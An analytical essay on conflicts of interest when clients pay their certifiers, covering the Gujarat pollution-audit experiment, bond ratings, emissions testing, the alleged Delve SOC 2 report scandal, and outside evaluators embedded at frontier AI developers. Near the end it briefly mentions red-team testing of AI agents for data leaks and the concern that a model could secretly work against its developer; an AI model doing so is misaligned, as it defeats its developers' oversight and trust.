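The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each reformed plant, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, half of them within ten days of the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

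Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at some plants still under the old system. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported 93 per cent of plants within the legal limit, and 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. In the surprise readings, 59 per cent of plants were over the limit and only 19 per cent were in that band. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to place it just below the limit, where it passes without standing out.

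Across all the pollutants, the results were as follows.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit when remeasured | 55.7 per cent | 61.5 per cent |
| Readings that auditors reported within the limit | 84.5 per cent | 66.9 per cent |
| Approximate false-pass rate | 65 per cent | 14 per cent |

The last row divides the surplus of reported passes by the share of readings that really failed. The result is a rough estimate, because emissions vary from day to day and some errors cancel out. By the same rough method, a report that a pollutant was within the limit was right about 66 per cent of the time under the old system and 92 per cent under the new one.

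In the second year, 15 firms audited plants under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, the effect on reported compliance was at least as large as in the whole sample. The same firms reported more truthfully at plants that could neither choose nor pay them, so the reform did not work just by attracting more honest firms. Firms might have sent their best staff to the reformed audits, but that too would have been a response to the new terms.

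The plants audited under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation is the typical distance of readings from their average). The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

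The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports were therefore a much greater threat to the worst polluters than to moderate ones. The average fall also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

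### Why nobody can credit one part of the reform

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements together because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the work or secretly share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with repeat measurements. And an auditor whom the plant cannot dismiss may still skip the sampling if the fee does not cover its cost.

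The accuracy bonus started a year later than the other reforms. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That suggests the bonus mattered, but the auditors had also just received accuracy scores for their first year's work, and the scores alone may have made some of them more careful.

During the surprise readings, auditors who had recently had a client rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the plant still chose and paid the auditor. This evidence is weaker, and Duflo and colleagues call it tentative, but it is the closest the experiment comes to showing what checks can do when clients pay the auditor.

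The experiment lasted two years, and the college teams might have started colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year under either system, but the main findings held after statistical corrections for this. Pollution is also unusually easy to recheck, since a second team can test the same chimney with the same instrument. The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they describe these numbers as far from definitive.

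### Accurate auditors who kept their clients

A few auditors were accurate even under the old system. In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ranked 17 auditors by how closely their reports matched the surprise readings. Fifteen understated pollution on average, seven of them by too much to be explained by chance. The worst auditors' reports were far from the surprise readings. It is not obvious how the accurate auditors stayed in business when most clients wanted flattering reports.

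Some plants probably chose accurate auditors because they wanted the regulator to believe them. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Plants whose auditor ranked at the 75th percentile for accuracy received 22 per cent fewer costly penalties than plants whose auditor ranked at the 25th. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the pollution the regulator had previously found at each plant. The more accurate auditors also seem to have charged about 12 per cent more, though with so few auditors this could easily be chance.

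If this reading is right, a good reputation was profitable for a minority of auditors whose clients were relatively clean, as in models where the owner of a good product seeks out a strict certifier. Reputation did not make the other auditors honest. The regulator also had to know which auditors were accurate, because accuracy is worth little to a client if the reader of the report cannot tell an accurate auditor from a lenient one.

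### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

The history of bond ratings provides a test in which the main change was who paid. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched, in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

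Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's removes the effect of anything that raised both, such as a stronger economy. According to a summary by Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), S&P's ratings rose by about 20 per cent of a rating category on average. That saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

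S&P's ratings could also have risen because the agency learned more about issuers. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, which examines the same period, argues that a contract between agency and issuer should improve the flow of private information. If so, S&P's earlier ratings might have been too low. The rise was concentrated among bonds with larger conflicts of interest, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since issuers of weaker bonds may also have had the most to explain. Comparing S&P with Moody's shows that S&P's ratings rose, but not which agency's ratings were right.

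Default records can help answer that question. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. If the agencies had been learning good news in confidence, those companies should have defaulted less. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment, because companies that stay with an agency may differ from others in ways the data do not record.

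Another study compared types of investment and found that agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to whichever type was earning them the most at the time, according to a summary published by Review of Finance. In 2005 they earned two and a half times as much from complex structured products as from corporate bonds, but by 2009 the bonds earned them more. The researchers suggest the most likely cause is that issuers pay for the ratings. However, the complex products were also new and hard to judge, so some of the optimistic ratings may have been honest mistakes.

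### Evidence in favour of issuer-paid ratings

Later comparisons provide weaker evidence against having clients pay. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* compares three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which was paid by investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's. Fitch's were more lenient, and their accuracy was similar or lower. Neither way of paying produced better ratings overall. The agencies also differ in many other ways, so S&P might have been even stricter if investors had paid. But the comparison shows that a certifier paid by its clients can outperform one that is not.

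Charging investors also creates a conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher yields. Some investors must set aside more capital when they hold poorly rated bonds, so they benefit from a generous rating on a high-yielding bond.

The argument that reputation keeps rating agencies reliable rests partly on their size. Penn State notes that Moody's, S&P and Fitch do at least 95 per cent of the world's corporate-bond rating business. Bonsall, a researcher there, has concluded that issuer-paid agencies act responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain. This may be true of corporate bonds, whose issuers are familiar and whose defaults are public, but not of every product the same agencies rate. Duflo and colleagues are less confident, and observe that in recent American history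 even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

### More garages, easier tests

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The fee is fixed at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can compete on convenience, service or the chance of a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

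Garages with more competitors nearby passed a slightly higher share of cars. Each extra garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points in the pass rate, depending on which features of the car and area the researchers controlled for. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so even the lower figure means an extra pass for about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

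A garage probably takes the risk for the driver's future business, which is worth far more than the test fee, just as tuition is worth far more to a karate school than the exam fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and a returning driver may bring repairs. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, about half of which was typically gross profit.

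The number of nearby garages was not random, so the researchers looked for patterns that only leniency would explain. The 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were close. Competition also had a stronger effect on older cars, whose test is easier to rig. A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer before the test, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier, but only one on newer cars.

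The study's main weakness is that nobody retested the cars. Neighbourhoods with many garages might have better-maintained cars, although this would not easily explain why competition mattered more for the easily rigged tests. Results from garages that tested their own fleets suggest that self-review need not produce easy passes. Where there were no rivals nearby, these garages had a pass rate about four percentage points lower than that of similar public garages, after allowing for mileage and model. Fleet vehicles may be more worn than their mileage and model indicate, but another possible reason is that a garage testing its own fleet, such as a police garage, has no repair business to gain from being lenient.

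Competition explains only part of the leniency in this trade. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates that inspectors using an older test, which measured exhaust at the tailpipe, fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed. It is hard to believe that so many owners had their cars repaired at once.

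### Factory audits paid for by the factory

Large brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Either the brand or the factory may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

The difference is in the same direction as in Gujarat, but this is weaker evidence that the payer caused it, because nobody assigned the payer at random or sent a second team to check the audits. A brand might pay for audits of the factories it distrusts and let the better ones pay for their own. Even honest auditors would then find fewer violations at the factories that paid.

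Auditors also reported fewer violations when they had less experience or training, and when they had audited the same factory before. An untrained auditor may miss a blocked fire exit because he doesn't know what to look for, and changing who pays him would not fix that. A returning auditor may have grown too friendly with the managers, or the managers may have fixed the faults from the last visit.

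Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) later studied when working conditions improved. Factories improved more when they faced a greater risk of exposure and when their customers were more sensitive to it. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat behaved similarly, cleaning up when a bad report was likely to have consequences. Highly trained auditors and a cooperative approach were also associated with improvement, especially together.

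### Two website seals with similar fees

Edelman compared two website seal programmes that both charged the sites they certified. TRUSTe's fee went up to $7,999 a year. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, an American business network, charged up to $7,000 for its privacy seal. If taking the client's money were enough to determine how reliable a seal was, the two programmes should have produced similar results.

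Among popular websites, three of BBBOnLine's 287 members (1 per cent) failed the safety rating described earlier, compared with 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe's members and 2.5 per cent of uncertified sites. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) finds that TRUSTe's poor result also holds among complex commercial sites, so its members did not fail only because they had more features to test.

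BBBOnLine was harder to join than TRUSTe. It required applicants to belong to their local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own statements. TRUSTe was also slow to act against members. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe since January 2003, none of which led it to require a member to change anything, and found a report of only two revocations in ten years.

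Nobody assigned websites to the two programmes at random, and BBBOnLine's good result rests on very few sites. Three of its 287 members failed the safety rating, compared with about seven if they had failed at the rate for uncertified sites, and chance could produce that difference. The rating also did not test the privacy standards that TRUSTe said it enforced.

TRUSTe's membership appears to have become less trustworthy over time. Using archived membership lists, which include less popular sites, Edelman estimated that 1.8 per cent of members were untrustworthy in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent in January 2006. He judged past members by their recent conduct, which may have been better or worse than when they joined. The trend fits his suggestion that a certifier can earn trust with good early members and then sell its certificate to worse ones.

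BBBOnLine's strictness kept its programme small. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants. A buyer looking for a safe website would seldom have seen its seal.

### Who chooses, who pays and who checks

The studies changed different things, so they cannot simply vote on whether client-pays works.

| Evidence | What differed | What stayed much the same | Result |
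|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors | Selection, payer, fee, checks and later a bonus | The auditing firms and the pollution limits | Far fewer false passes |
| S&P in 1974 | The payer | The agency and the benchmark | Higher ratings for some bonds |
| New York garages | The number of rivals | The fee rules and the driver's right to choose | Slightly more passes |
| Factory audits | The payer, and the auditors' training and familiarity with the factory | The kind of audit | Fewer reported violations when the factory paid |
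| Website seals | The entry requirements | Payment by the website | Worse members for the laxer seal |

S&P's switch is the best evidence that who pays can matter by itself, but the switch also gave issuers some power over the agency, because they could threaten to stop paying. The rise was modest, and Qin and Zhou's results suggest that other differences between certifiers can outweigh it.

None of the studies isolates the effect of letting clients choose their auditors. The New York study comes closest, because drivers always paid the fee and it was the same at every garage. How easily drivers could go elsewhere varied, and that was enough to affect the results. A rule that fixed auditors' fees but let clients choose among them would still leave auditors under pressure to keep clients, and might increase that pressure because they could no longer compete on price.

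Checks only work if they are frequent enough. New York's inspectors made nearly 7,000 overt and covert visits to garages in 2010, at least one per garage, and suspended or revoked 175 licences. But the garages did about seven million of the tests in the study each year, roughly a thousand for every visit. In Gujarat the college teams repeated one reading in five. The regulator there could strike off dishonest auditors long before the experiment, but had no second measurement to identify them.

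In New York, the number of nearby rivals had a small effect on garages' pass rates, and even a sixth rival made a difference. Newer garages, which had few regular customers, responded most strongly. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition barely changed their cars' pass rates. Competition therefore seems to matter mainly when clients are willing to switch.

The last difference is whether candidates had to be examined. Gujarat's plants and New York's drivers did, so examiners saw bad candidates as well as good ones. Websites could choose whether to get a seal, and those that most needed to look trustworthy had a strong reason to buy an easy one. The clean plants in Gujarat that apparently hired accurate auditors had to buy an audit anyway, and wanted one that the regulator would believe.

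## Certificates sold to AI vendors, and the Delve case

An AI vendor can show its customers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or certification to AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). In all three cases, the vendor chooses and pays the examiner. The three differ in what the examiner looks at and who checks the examiner.

### A certificate for how a company manages AI

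ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Sigman (2025) writes in *ISO 42001* that the standard's requirements for an AI management system include 38 controls under nine objectives, covering areas such as risk assessment, data management and the AI system life cycle. Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that sells audits against the standard.

An audit has two stages. In the first, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reads the company's policies and judges whether the company is ready. In the second, which takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff and collects evidence that they follow those policies. The certifier issues the certificate once the company has corrected any faults. The certificate lasts three years, and shorter audits in the second and third years cover only a sample of the controls.

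Because companies can correct faults before the certification decision, nearly all of them could pass even if the examiner is strict. A karate teacher who lets only well-prepared students take the test also passes nearly all of them.

Like any management-system certificate, this one does not show that the product is safe. Suppose two vendors sell hospitals a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses. One chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions and the other once in 200. An auditor can check that each vendor assessed the risk, tested its chatbot and had a responsible manager accept the result. If both did this, both can get the certificate, even though one chatbot gives dangerous answers fifty times as often. A good auditor would ask how the vendor justified accepting the higher rate, but the standard contains no number that the vendor has to meet.

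Certifiers' advertising makes it easy to miss that certification covers a company's processes rather than the AI itself. DNV's *The 8 steps to certification* begins with the need for "safe, reliable and ethical AI" and then promises peace of mind that a certified company has adequate processes. Sigman adds that certification does not by itself mean that a company complies with any AI law.

A buyer can check who accredited the certifier. Oracle, for example, got its certificate from Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor. Before accrediting a certifier, the accreditor watches it perform an audit and reviews its methods and the competence of its staff. It repeats this process every year. Since July 2025, a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has added requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors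 need to know about AI.

These checks are probably better at finding incompetence than dishonesty, because a certifier knows when the accreditor is present. In Gujarat, by contrast, the college teams arrived unannounced and repeated the auditors' measurements.

Some certificates are also unaccredited. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first in the world with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard was out. Part of the demand for the certificate comes from Microsoft, which requires it from some suppliers whose use of AI it considers high-risk.

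### A report on data security

SOC 2 is older and isn't specific to AI. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, introduced the SOC family of reports in 2011. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months.

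In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor designs the tests, records each result and gives an overall opinion. The report can therefore list failures, and accountants object to vendors who talk about "passing" SOC 2 or being "SOC 2 compliant". The report has no fixed expiry date, but customers usually expect a new one each year.

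A vendor can ask the auditor to include some controls over its AI. Without these additions, the vendor can get a clean report for keeping patients' records secure even if its chatbot gives every patient bad advice.

State boards of accountancy license and oversee SOC 2 auditors, and in peer review another accounting firm examines a sample of their work. SOC 2 reports go only to readers who know enough about the company and its services to understand them. This protects confidential details, but it also means few people see two reports from the same auditor.

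### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 is closer to what a buyer of AI probably has in mind. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. An auditor reviews the vendor's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or otherwise misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, and testers repeat their tests every quarter because agents change often.

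Such tests can catch a dangerous chatbot that a review of procedures would miss, but they cover only the attacks the testers thought of. AIUC approves the auditors itself and benefits when more vendors adopt its standard, much as a martial-arts headquarters earns more when its schools hold more tests. Unlike the headquarters, an insurer can also lose money when a vendor passes that should have failed.

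| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner assesses | How the company manages AI | Controls over customers' data | An agent's behaviour and the controls around it |
| Who examines | A certification body | A licensed US accounting firm | An auditor and testers |
| Who pays | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with yearly checks | No fixed term, usually renewed yearly | One year, with quarterly tests |
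| Who checks the examiner | An accreditor, if the certifier has one | State boards and peer reviewers | AIUC |

### The firm between the client and the auditor

Many software companies now prepare for SOC 2 audits with third-party software that collects evidence from their systems and organises it for the auditor. Dozens of firms sell such software. They aren't accounting firms, so they cannot sign the report, but many refer clients to accountants who can.

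In February 2026 the profession's own magazine, Journal of Accountancy, warned about this trade. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours, and networks of small accounting firms, some with overseas operations, that sign large numbers of reports. An auditor at Schellman complained that any five reports from such a firm would be identical apart from the client's logo. The accountants quoted accept that the software saves time, but they worry that the vendors set the price and the deadline, and that an auditor who wants the work has to fit the examination to both.

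The critics all work for firms that compete with the cheap auditors, and the article gives no figures on how common the problem is. But the incentive they describe is real, and it is stronger than the usual incentive to please a paying client. In the earlier example, a certifier with 40 equally profitable clients had reason to fail a bad one if the chance of exposure was at least 2.5 per cent. Suppose one software vendor sent it 30 of those clients and would withdraw them all if the certifier became difficult. Failing a single client could then cost the certifier three-quarters of its future profit, so it would have reason to fail that client only if the chance of exposure was at least 75 per cent.

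### The accusation against Delve

Delve is one of these software vendors. Two dropouts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded it in 2023. It joined Y Combinator, a well-known programme for start-ups, and reached a valuation of $300 million. Its selling point was speed, which it attributed to AI.

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to warn them that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports was public, and that Delve was writing the reports itself. In March 2026, someone who worked for one of those clients published a long investigation under a pseudonym. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that it relied on firms that signed whatever they received.

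The author has an obvious grievance, and admits that rival vendors made contact after the leak. The author also admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be untrue, accepted minutes for a board meeting that never took place, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to a customer's security questions. These admissions may make the account more credible, because they reflect badly on the author.

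Of the 575 leaked text files, 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, an information-security standard. The most frequently repeated claim is that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a retelling whose title treats the allegation as proven, says they matched "down to the same typo".

The figure comes from a text search in which DeepDelver found one sentence about endpoint security in 493 files and a different, ungrammatical sentence in 492. Both sentences come from the section in which a company describes its own systems, where a template is least surprising. The search shows that almost every report shared some standard text, but not how much of each report was the same.

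Other parts of the leak are more damaging. Some drafts belonged to clients who had not yet supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. According to DeepDelver, those drafts already contained the auditor's tests, the results and a favourable opinion. Someone had also entered nonsense such as "sdf" in rows of the spreadsheet, apparently to test the system, and the system generated audit reports on a company called "sdf". One draft had the cover of one accounting firm and the licence number of another.

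According to all 259 Type II reports, the auditor also could not test how the client handled security incidents, announced changes in key staff or deleted a departing customer's data, because the client had had no incidents, changed no key staff and lost no customers. If 95 per cent of companies go three months without a significant change in key staff or their roles, the chance that 259 separate companies would all do so is about two in a million. Even at 99 per cent, the chance is only about 7 per cent. Some of the files may be tests or duplicates, but this result would be likely only if the files covered very few real companies.

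The sentences must therefore have come from a template. That would be harmless if an auditor later replaced them with real findings. DeepDelver compared one client's draft with its published report, found no difference except the auditor's digital signature, and says the same was true for other clients. This is the most serious evidence in the post, but it also most needs an independent check, because the post shows only a few examples.

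### Delve's answer

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* of 20 March 2026 denied that the company issued any audit reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors test each client's controls and issue the final report, and that clients may choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. It described the minutes and policies as templates for clients to correct, and attributed the similar wording to the standards that every client has to meet.

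Part of this is persuasive. Two companies that use the same cloud provider and the same list of controls will need similar paragraphs, and a sensible auditor would not rewrite them each time. The leaked reports also came from a spreadsheet of one accounting firm's current audits, so they do not represent all of Delve's more than 1,700 customers. A single firm would likely reuse its own template.

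But common standards cannot explain why every client had the same test results. Delve also described a process in which the draft report comes before the auditors' testing. A draft at that stage could properly contain the company's description of itself, but not the results of tests that nobody had done. Delve did not say whether its drafts contained such results.

The documents themselves are hard to dismiss because of an earlier email the chief executive sent to clients after the leak. In the text DeepDelver reproduces, the chief executive acknowledged that the public spreadsheet had contained links to draft audit reports but denied that this affected the validity of anyone's audit.

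### What has happened since

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. One founder described this as "parting ways", according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. In a video released on 3 April, the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context.

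According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, of a TechCrunch article from 4 April, Delve also dropped audit firms that fell short and offered its clients free repeat audits. Its chief executive said that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. These concessions fit poorly with the assurance two weeks earlier that the auditors in Delve's network were established firms used across the industry, though they are not an admission of fraud.

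The repeat audits could answer the main question if a new auditor examined a random sample of the old clients and published how many lacked the controls their reports described. That share would approximate the false-pass rate. The auditor would need records from the original period, because clients who had read the news would have had time to add missing controls.

Y Combinator's decision was a business partner's choice and established nothing about the audits. WeMoral also reports that a class action followed, but that too begins with allegations. No court, regulator or professional body appears to have ruled on whether Delve wrote auditors' conclusions or whether its auditors skipped their tests. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* treats the claims as unverified but specific enough to take seriously, which is a reasonable position for an outsider.

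### Reading five reports instead of one

In May 2026 the AICPA changed its advice to peer reviewers. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* does not mention Delve, but it describes the fault that the leak seemed to reveal. If a firm's SOC 2 examinations have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, reviewers should conclude that the work is "nonconforming", meaning that it does not meet professional standards.

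The guidance warns that reading a single file is often not enough. A copied report can look respectable until it is compared with another. When reviewers see unreasonably short deadlines or other warning signs, they may pick several examinations, often about five, led by different partners, and compare them with one another and with earlier years. After a bad result, the firm may have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review its finished work. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work.

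Five reports are enough to catch a firm that copies nearly everything. They are less likely to catch one that copies occasionally, because the reviewer needs at least two copies in the sample to notice. If the reviewer picks five reports at random, the chance of getting at least two copies is 81 per cent when half of the firm's reports are copies and 26 per cent when a fifth are.

In peer review, too, the firm under review normally hires and pays the reviewer. The profession partly makes up for this with "enhanced oversight", in which an expert rechecks a reviewer's conclusion about a particular examination. These rules bind accountants but don't cover a software vendor that promises clients a clean report in a few days. The accountants who work with the vendor may still have to answer for its promises. A member of an AICPA working group told the magazine in February that accountants can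 be liable for false claims a third party makes on their behalf.

### Whether any AI certificate was involved

The leaked reports concerned data security, and the leaked ISO forms were for ISO 27001. None of the leaked material shows a false certificate of AI safety, or even a false ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the case is not an example of an AI safety certificate mill.

Delve sold help with AI standards, and its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, includes ISO/IEC 42001 among those it supports. Delve's *ISO 42001*, a sales page, advertises compliance "in days, not months", though its timetable allows one to two weeks for setting up the software and one to three weeks for the audit. The audit time is about what Sigman considers normal, but the time allowed for building the management system to be audited is unusually short.

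DeepDelver claims that Delve's software did not cover ISO/IEC 42001 and that outside consultants did that work by hand. If so, the ISO/IEC 42001 clients may have received more individual attention than the SOC 2 clients did. Delve's compliance page lists Delve itself as ISO/IEC 42001 "Compliant" and "Continuously monitored". The entry offers a report for download but does not name a certifier.

### How far the belt comparison holds

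In a belt factory, the seller is also the examiner, almost nobody fails the exams, and onlookers trust the belt without checking it. The Delve case can be compared on each point, as long as the allegations are treated as unproven.

In most karate schools the teacher is also the examiner, but Delve and its auditors were separate. Nobody disputes that Delve prepared the client, collected the evidence and offered an auditor from its own network. If Delve also wrote the conclusions, as DeepDelver alleges, the separation was only formal, and the firm that sold the preparation also judged the result. ISO's ban on consultancy by certifiers would not prevent this kind of conflict, in which the consultant writes the verdict and the certifier only signs it.

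The client was told that no Delve customer had ever failed an audit. That may have been a salesperson's exaggeration, and even a perfect record proves little if companies can fix their problems first. An audit conclusion written in advance could not depend on the evidence, so it would be a much clearer sign of a certificate mill than any pass rate.

The price supports the same conclusion. When DeepDelver asked one of the audit firms for a quote, a director offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate together for less than $2,000. At $50 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 40 hours of work on two audits, with nothing left for other costs. Many of Gujarat's auditors had likewise accepted fees too low to pay for the samples they were supposed to take.

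In Spence's model, a credential is informative when better candidates can earn it with less effort. Delve's alleged process reversed this condition, because a company that cared about the truth would have had to rewrite the policies and hold the meetings, while a careless one could click "accept". DeepDelver estimates that accepting Delve's default answers took about four hours plus two hours per employee, or 44 hours for a company of twenty. DeepDelver's own company needed more than 200 hours when it later did the work properly.

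A single client in the leak had replaced the standard description with a detailed and apparently accurate account of its own security. Its report still contained the same tests and conclusions as the other clients' reports, so the auditor had not tested many of the measures it described. This client may have been more competent than most, but its certificate did not show that, just as a belt from a lax martial-arts school does not distinguish an able student from the others.

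The auditor seems to have mattered as well. DeepDelver found that another Delve client had used a better-known audit firm and received a report with tests written specifically for that company. But an honest examiner can still be misled if somebody else prepares the evidence. The report's description of the company's security still contained Delve's standard text, some of it allegedly untrue.

On the third point, the comparison holds only in part. DeepDelver says that quite a few large customers never looked at the report and just ticked a box. Others asked to see the penetration test (a simulated attack on the company's systems) and the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company could not produce a real version of either, and it lost several deals. Those customers tested the SOC 2 report as a sparring partner tests a purple belt. A purchasing department that accepts any valid report leaves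 this testing to other customers, who have no reason to tell it what they found.

Even the strict customers could not see that hundreds of other companies had the same report, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and each customer normally sees only one. Students in a karate class, by contrast, can watch everyone who holds the belt. People could compare the reports only after someone left a spreadsheet open by mistake. Under the earlier reputation test, confidentiality keeps the chance of exposure low however bad the reports are.

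Customer reviews are no better a check. In early February 2026, six weeks before the accusations became public, reviewers on AWS Marketplace praised Delve for its patient support staff and for saving them time. They may well have been right about both, and parents can be just as sincere in praising a friendly karate teacher, but neither kind of praise shows whether the examiner was strict.

The two cases differ most in who is responsible for the false impression. Unlike most children with an unearned black belt, a SOC 2 client signs a statement that the description of its security is accurate, and it repeats that description to customers who hand over medical or financial records. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the reports are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

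A lawsuit against Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, shows how that could happen. After hackers broke into its systems, a class action filed on 1 April 2026 accused Mercor of failing to maintain basic security. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by the compliance company Captain Compliance, blames the breach on Mercor's trust in a fraudulent compliance start-up. Nobody has proved that link. Either way, the people whose data were exposed sued Mercor, which held the data, and had probably never heard of its auditor.

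## Audits of frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, can buy the same certificates as any other vendor. Those certificates mainly address risks to a vendor's own customers, rather than whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon or would secretly work against its developer. Some developers have begun voluntarily letting outside evaluators into their offices to study those questions. Illinois has passed a law that will require outside audits, and a bill in Congress would go further.

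### Evaluators in the office

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable models, now had "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees work at Anthropic on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although banks do not choose their examiners and cannot remove them.

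Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and with the consulting company Accenture. Both get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. A consultancy that also helped its clients use Anthropic's models would have something to lose from a harsh report, even if it owned no shares.

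It is less clear whether Anthropic pays METR for this work. METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments by August 2026, so it probably does not need one developer's fees. However, its independence also depends on who made those commitments.

OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, which lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The nonprofit and its staff take no payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the six weeks.

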